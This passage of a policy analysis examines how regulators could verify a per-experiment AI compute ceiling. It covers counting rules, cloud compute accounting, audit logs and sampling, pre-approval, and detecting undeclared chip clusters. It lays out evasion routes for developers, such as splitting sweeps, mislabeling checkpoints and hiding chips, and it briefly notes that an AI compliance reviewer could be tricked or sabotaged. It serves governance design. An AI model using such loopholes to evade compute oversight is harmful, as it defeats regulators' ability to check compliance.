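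Intent should affect the penalty more than whether runs count as one experiment. If a team honestly believed that two runs were separate and the authority disagrees, the runs should still count as one, but the team didn't split them to stay under the limit and deserves a milder response.

### The clause applied to three cases

The table uses the ceiling of 10^21 FLOP and leaves out tests and crashed runs.

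| Case | What counts together | Total (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer project | sweep, main run and continuation | 1.8×10^21 | fails |
| The same sweep, with the main run 200 days later and no continuation | sweep and main run | 1.4×10^21 | fails |
| Smaller project: 10 settings instead of 40, no continuation | sweep and main run | 9.5×10^20 | passes |
| Another group repeats the main run, using the published settings | only its own run | 8×10^20 | passes |
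| Five groups agree to run one seed each and pool the results | all five runs of 4×10^20 | 2×10^21 | fails |
| Two unrelated projects in one company share a code library | nothing | 7×10^20 and 6×10^20 | both pass |

The optimizer project breaks the rule because all of its runs test whether the new optimizer works. Waiting 200 days takes the team outside the presumption, but the sweep still counts toward the total because the team used it to choose the main run's settings. The sweep was legal when the team ran it. The breach would come with the main run, and the team can work out the total before starting it. The smaller project stays within the ceiling by testing a quarter of the settings and not continuing the main run. Its conclusions will be weaker, which is an intended effect of the ceiling.

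The genuine replication passes even though it answers the same question as the original study, because the second group repeated the work from new random parameters instead of dividing it with the first group. The second group may use the first group's published code and ask the first group questions. Any sweep it needs to get the optimizer working counts towards its own total.

Arranged replications are less clear. When five groups each run one seed and pool the results, no group has its own conclusion, and together they have run one five-seed experiment. If each group ran a complete comparison and published its own answer, the five would count separately, even if one funder paid for them all. A company could abuse this by paying outside laboratories to "replicate" work that it wanted done anyway. An inspector would then have to rely on the splitting clause and look for evidence that the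 company had planned the pieces as one experiment.

The clause on ordinary sharing leaves another gap. Two companies could take turns publishing sweeps that the other needs, and each could use the other's settings without adding the compute to its own total. If they agreed to do this, they would be dividing the work, and their totals would count together. If they did it without an agreement, because it suited them both, nothing in the draft would stop them. Closing the gap would mean counting the compute behind a published paper toward the total of every laboratory that reads it.

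The easiest case is two projects that share code but aren't testing it. Suppose one team is studying optimizers and another is training a model to read X-rays, and both use the company's standard training library. Neither team needs the other's results, so their compute is counted separately. But if the library contained a new optimizer and the company wanted to see how it performed on both tasks before adopting it, the two projects would be one experiment on the optimizer, using 1.3×10^21 FLOP in total.

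If the two teams shared a starting model as well as code, each would have to add the compute used to train that model to its own total. A model that took 2×10^20 FLOP to train would bring the projects to 9×10^20 and 8×10^20 FLOP, both under the limit. They would still count as separate experiments, just as they would if two strangers had downloaded the same public model.

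## Checking a declared count

The draft clause settles which runs an inspector should add together, but the inspector has to know that those runs took place. A team could bring its reported total under the ceiling by leaving out part of a sweep. How much an inspector has to see depends on whether the limit applies to runs, projects or organizations.

| Limit on each | What the inspector has to establish | Where the evidence is |
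|---|---|---|
| Run | when each run started and stopped, its FLOP, and its links to other runs | job logs, checkpoints, network traffic |
| Project | all of that, plus the question each run was meant to answer | research plans, code, messages, interviews |
| Organization | total FLOP, and who owns or rents the chips | bills, chip registers, company records |

An organization's total compute is the easiest to check because the inspector doesn't need to know what the chips were doing. Checking a project limit requires knowing what each computation was for, which no instrument on a chip can measure, so that limit is the hardest to check.

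### What cloud providers can measure

Many teams rent their chips from companies that keep detailed records for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using these records to enforce AI rules. Its method, compute accounting, estimates how much computation a customer used without looking at the customer's code or data.

The simplest version multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed and by the hours the customer rented them. No run can use more compute than the customer had, so this total is an upper bound on any single run. Under a ceiling of 10^21 FLOP, a provider could clear every customer who rented less than about 280 H100-hours. (For 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, the figure is 140.)

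The bound is of little use for larger customers. At half the rated speed, the optimizer project's 1.8×10^21 FLOP takes about 1,010 H100-hours, from which the provider would calculate an upper bound of 3.6×10^21 FLOP. The bill would be the same whether the customer had done one run or the 122 that the team did.

Providers can also measure the work directly. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute, and a provider can track memory traffic and power use. Data passing between two machines suggests that they are working on the same job, even if the provider can't tell what the job is. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and learned that providers often collect such measurements already, to improve their services. The measurements would help an inspector see where one run stops and another begins.

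Cloud providers avoid looking at customers' code, data and settings. They can't see which checkpoint a job loaded, so a continued run looks like a new one. A customer could also split a run across several providers. Heim and colleagues recommend recording how fast a customer can compute as well as the total, because someone training a frontier model in installments still needs an unusually fast cluster for each one. That works for runs that need tens of thousands of chips, but it would fail for a 10^21 FLOP ceiling, since a customer can reach it with eight H100s and wouldn't stand out.

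Distinguishing training from other work is less reliable than adding up the compute used. Researchers have trained programs to recognize different kinds of AI model from the behavior of the chips, with 95% accuracy on a public set of more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues caution that the test jobs were probably more uniform than real ones, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator.

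Later work has mostly been theoretical. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2024), by Seferis and Fist, concludes that providers could probably detect customers who split or modify their jobs to avoid regulation, and proposes a method based on realistic assumptions about what providers can do. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes tools being built to check claims such as "this compute is only being used for inference". Amodo wants companies and governments to decide which claims to check first, because some tools work for only one claim. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues ask the US government to speed up the development of such tools.

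### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies compute accounting to a whole data center. The owner keeps a registry of everything the chips did. A verifier tests the registry, for example by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. The owner then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

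Scher and Thiergart had very large training runs in mind. The table shows how their argument changes for a research ceiling, using the three organizations from the comparison of limits. It assumes a 30-day month and chips running at their full rated speed, the cautious assumption for an inspector.

| | H100-hours in a month | Unexplained share that could hide a run of 10^24 FLOP | Unexplained share that could hide an experiment of 10^21 FLOP |
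|---|---|---|---|
| University group (8 H100s) | 5,760 | none is large enough | 4.9% |
| Start-up (256 H100s) | 184,320 | none is large enough | 0.15% |
| Frontier company (100,000 H100s) | 72 million | 0.39% | 0.0004% |

An inspector could plausibly account for 95% of the university group's chip-hours, but nobody could account for a frontier company's to within a few parts in a million, because the hours lost to idle and broken chips alone would exceed that margin many times over.

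Rerunning jobs also requires a data center that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. They expect most of the approaches in their report to need years of development.

### Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme

The most detailed recent plan for company records is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026). It is designed to check what share of its compute a company uses to improve its models, as a compute-share target would require. It doesn't measure individual experiments, but a per-experiment ceiling would need many of the same records. The scheme has four steps.

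**The company logs its work.** Every job goes into a database with the GPU-hours it used (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). For a research job, the log also records:

- the owner, the type of chip and the time window;
- the code and datasets;
- pointers to any jobs or AI agents that this job started;
- a pointer to the AI agent that started the job, if there was one.

When the company runs a finished model, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the output feeds into training.

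**The company converts and classifies the hours.** It first converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion method can determine whether an experiment near the ceiling exceeds it. Suppose a newer chip is rated at twice the H100's speed but reaches 40% of its rated speed in practice, while the H100 reaches 50%. If a team uses the newer chip for 300 hours, an auditor who converts by rated speed gets 600 H100-hours, or 1.07×10^21 FLOP at 50%, which is over the ceiling. The chip actually performed 8.5×10^20 FLOP, which is under it.

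AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. The company separately estimates how much of its compute was idle, for instance because chips were broken or newly installed.

The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. In one example, 64% of the company's compute goes to capability research, 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer use that feeds back into training, 4% to other research and 4% to programs that check for misuse. The remaining 7% is idle. The company would also explain its methods, publish its chip-conversion ratios, estimate its error rate and list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would describe around 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional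 to their compute.

**An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.**

The random sample is a good way to catch repeated misclassification. If 5% of the compute in the sampled category went to capability research, 30 draws would include at least one such project 79% of the time. At 1%, the chance is 26% for a single disclosure but rises above 99.9% over a year of disclosures every two weeks. Someone still has to recognize the project from the company's description.

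Sampling is much worse at catching a single violation. If an auditor drew 30 of the frontier company's projects from a month, weighted by compute, and one experiment of 4×10^21 FLOP was illegal, the chance of drawing it would be about 0.09%. Splitting the experiment into four wouldn't change the odds much, because the pieces would use the same total compute, but an auditor who drew one piece would then have to find the other three.

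#### How well it would survive cheating

Dean and Larsen argue that this baseline is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Executives might lie, and staff might classify doubtful work in the company's favor without thinking of it as lying, or hide work from their own leadership. Dean and Larsen want companies to make the disclosures through a channel with penalties for misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move to something with real liability, such as financial disclosures.

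AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about inspections. It argues that human auditors may find it largely trivial to spot prohibited training or research, because companies already save logs of their experiments and submitted jobs. Those logs are good evidence partly because researchers keep them for their own use. Once a log can make an experiment illegal, researchers have a reason to write the log differently, so Dean and Larsen's caution seems better founded.

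They also argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat, but this is an estimate for a system nobody has tried at a frontier company. An error of that size might be acceptable for a compute-share target. But if it means 6% of all the company's compute, the company with 100,000 H100s could misreport 7.7×10^24 FLOP a month, enough for 7,700 experiments at the ceiling. A scheme can therefore be accurate enough to show that a company has moved most of its chips to other work, but not that every experiment was legal.

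### Rebuilding an experiment from its log

For the cases that an auditor does examine, Dean and Larsen's fields are useful. The optimizer project would appear in the log like this, at half the rated speed:

1. There are 120 jobs of about 2.8 H100-hours each. They have the same owner, code and dataset, and if one program or AI agent launched them all, the pointers lead back to it. Together they used 337 hours.
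2. A researcher starts the main run by hand two days later, and it takes 449 hours. No pointer connects it to the sweep, but the owner, code and dataset match.
3. A third entry with the same code takes another 225 hours. It could be the continuation or a repeat with a new seed.
4. The total is 1,011 hours, or 1.8×10^21 FLOP.

The auditor can reconstruct the project from this, but can't tell which runs continued earlier ones. If the third entry is a continuation, the model was trained with a total of 1.2×10^21 FLOP, which breaks a per-run limit. If it is a repeat, neither run breaks the limit.

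| Field | What it helps an auditor find | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | everything one person or team ran | colleagues can divide a sweep between them |
| Code and datasets | runs that test the same method | a shared library links unrelated projects, and a copied file under a new name hides a link |
| Time window | the order of runs, and those within the 180-day presumption | a patient team can wait |
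| Pointers between jobs | all the trials that one program or agent launched | jobs that people start by hand may have no pointer |
| Output that feeds into training | generated text, and so possible teacher models | the text may pass through several files before training |
| Starting checkpoint (not a separate field for research jobs) | lineage | a team can alter the file slightly before loading it |
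| Settings and seed (not separate fields) | sweeps and exempt repeats | a team can mislabel a new setting as a repeat |

A ceiling would have to make the last two fields required. Sometimes the code names the checkpoint it loads, but an auditor shouldn't have to search for it. The simplest identifier is a fingerprint, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so in a disputed case the auditor would have to compare the models' parameters. A lightly altered copy has parameters close to the original's, whereas models that began from different random values have very different ones.

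The pointers will matter more as AI agents run more experiments. A researcher might ask an agent to improve an optimizer and come back to 400 runs that the agent chose itself. All of them trace back to one request, which is better evidence of a common purpose than most human teams leave.

### Reports and approval before a run

Inspectors can use a log to check what has already happened, while the advance reports in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which cover runs above 10^22 FLOP, let them check the plans before a run starts. Staff of the coalition's technical body may examine the training data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what, and may refuse the run if the developer doesn't give them enough access. Because the data may include medical or banking records, inspectors are not allowed to take away any data or storage devices.

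The American and Chinese inspectors who approve the run must both be at the facility, and either can withhold approval or demand changes. Once the run begins, the technical body may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, including the final model.

Inspectors who read the code before a run can see whether it loads an earlier checkpoint, which settles the lineage question. They can also agree on small changes in advance, so the developer only has to report each change instead of stopping for permission. A rule for experiments would need similar flexibility, because research plans change. The optimizer team decided to continue its main run only after seeing that the model was still improving, so its first report could not have included the extra 4×10^20 FLOP. The team would have to amend the report before continuing.

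The procedure would be hard to apply to smaller experiments, though. The draft's reporting threshold is ten times the hypothetical ceiling, so inspectors would never hear about an experiment close to the limit. If every project needed approval, a company with 500 projects a month would need about 17 approvals a day, each with two signatures. If teams had to report anything above a tenth of the ceiling, eight H100s at half speed would reach the reporting level in about seven hours. At that pace, most of the review would have to be automatic.

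For a limit on an organization, the draft's chip register would be more useful. Governments must list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster large enough to require monitoring, and update the list at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Multiplying the number of chips by the time the owner had them gives an upper bound on what the owner computed.

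### Verifying restrictions on research

Scher listed 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on research. He had in mind rules that ban research by topic, but some of these checks would be easier to use with a FLOP ceiling.

One of them is pre-registration, in which researchers submit their plans to the authority before they start, as they already do for clinical trials. Under a ceiling, the authority would need only the research question, the planned runs and their estimated FLOP, without the predictions that a topic ban requires. Scher expects pre-registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. A team that runs an unregistered experiment also can't easily claim to have misunderstood the rule. Pre-registration would be valuable for a project limit, since the team would have to write down its purpose before it knew which answer would keep the total low.

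Scher also suggests that organizations keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing jobs, and give inspectors selected ones on request. This is less intrusive than having auditors permanently on site, but the evidence is weaker because inspectors see only what the organization kept. A cryptographically signed ledger of code would make it harder to rewrite the history later, but it would not reveal code that nobody entered.

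An AI system could review all of an organization's code, experiment logs and research documents. Scher proposes that it report only findings about compliance, so that human inspectors don't learn trade secrets. Under a ceiling, the system could search for runs that test the same method under different project names, a search that would take a person weeks at a large company. Inspectors would have to make sure that the review covers everything it should, and that nobody has tricked or sabotaged the system.

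Automatic classifiers could also help by identifying chip activity from the user's identity and measurements such as power draw and memory traffic. Scher notes that a rule is easy to enforce this way only if it draws a simple line, such as the one between training and running a model. Under a ceiling, a classifier could flag unreported training, but it could not distinguish a sweep of one optimizer from 120 unrelated student projects.

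The catalogue also includes resident auditors, modeled on the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They could ask a researcher why she started a run, which is often the quickest way to establish its purpose. A cheaper measure is to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that nobody is doing prohibited research. Scher thinks these statements would be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

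### Clusters that nobody declares

These checks apply only to chips and organizations the authority knows about. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher writes that he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world, though his paper did not attempt a full analysis.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is 1,250 times as many chips as an eight-chip server holds. Sales and company records can help trace chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. Even 400,000 such chips could fill 50,000 eight-chip servers.

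Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring a declared facility remains workable as the limit falls, though it costs more because more places need monitoring. Efforts to find hidden chips would fail first. Tracking every new chip from the factory would stop the hidden stock from growing but would not find chips people already have.

A hidden team that wants to use its discoveries at scale may be tempted to move to a large monitored cluster, which would give inspectors a second chance to catch it. Scher proposes checking the code there for methods that nobody has declared. If inspectors found a new optimizer that worked suspiciously well and had no registered experiments behind it, they would have reason to ask where it came from. The check would miss a team that also has enough hidden chips for the larger run.
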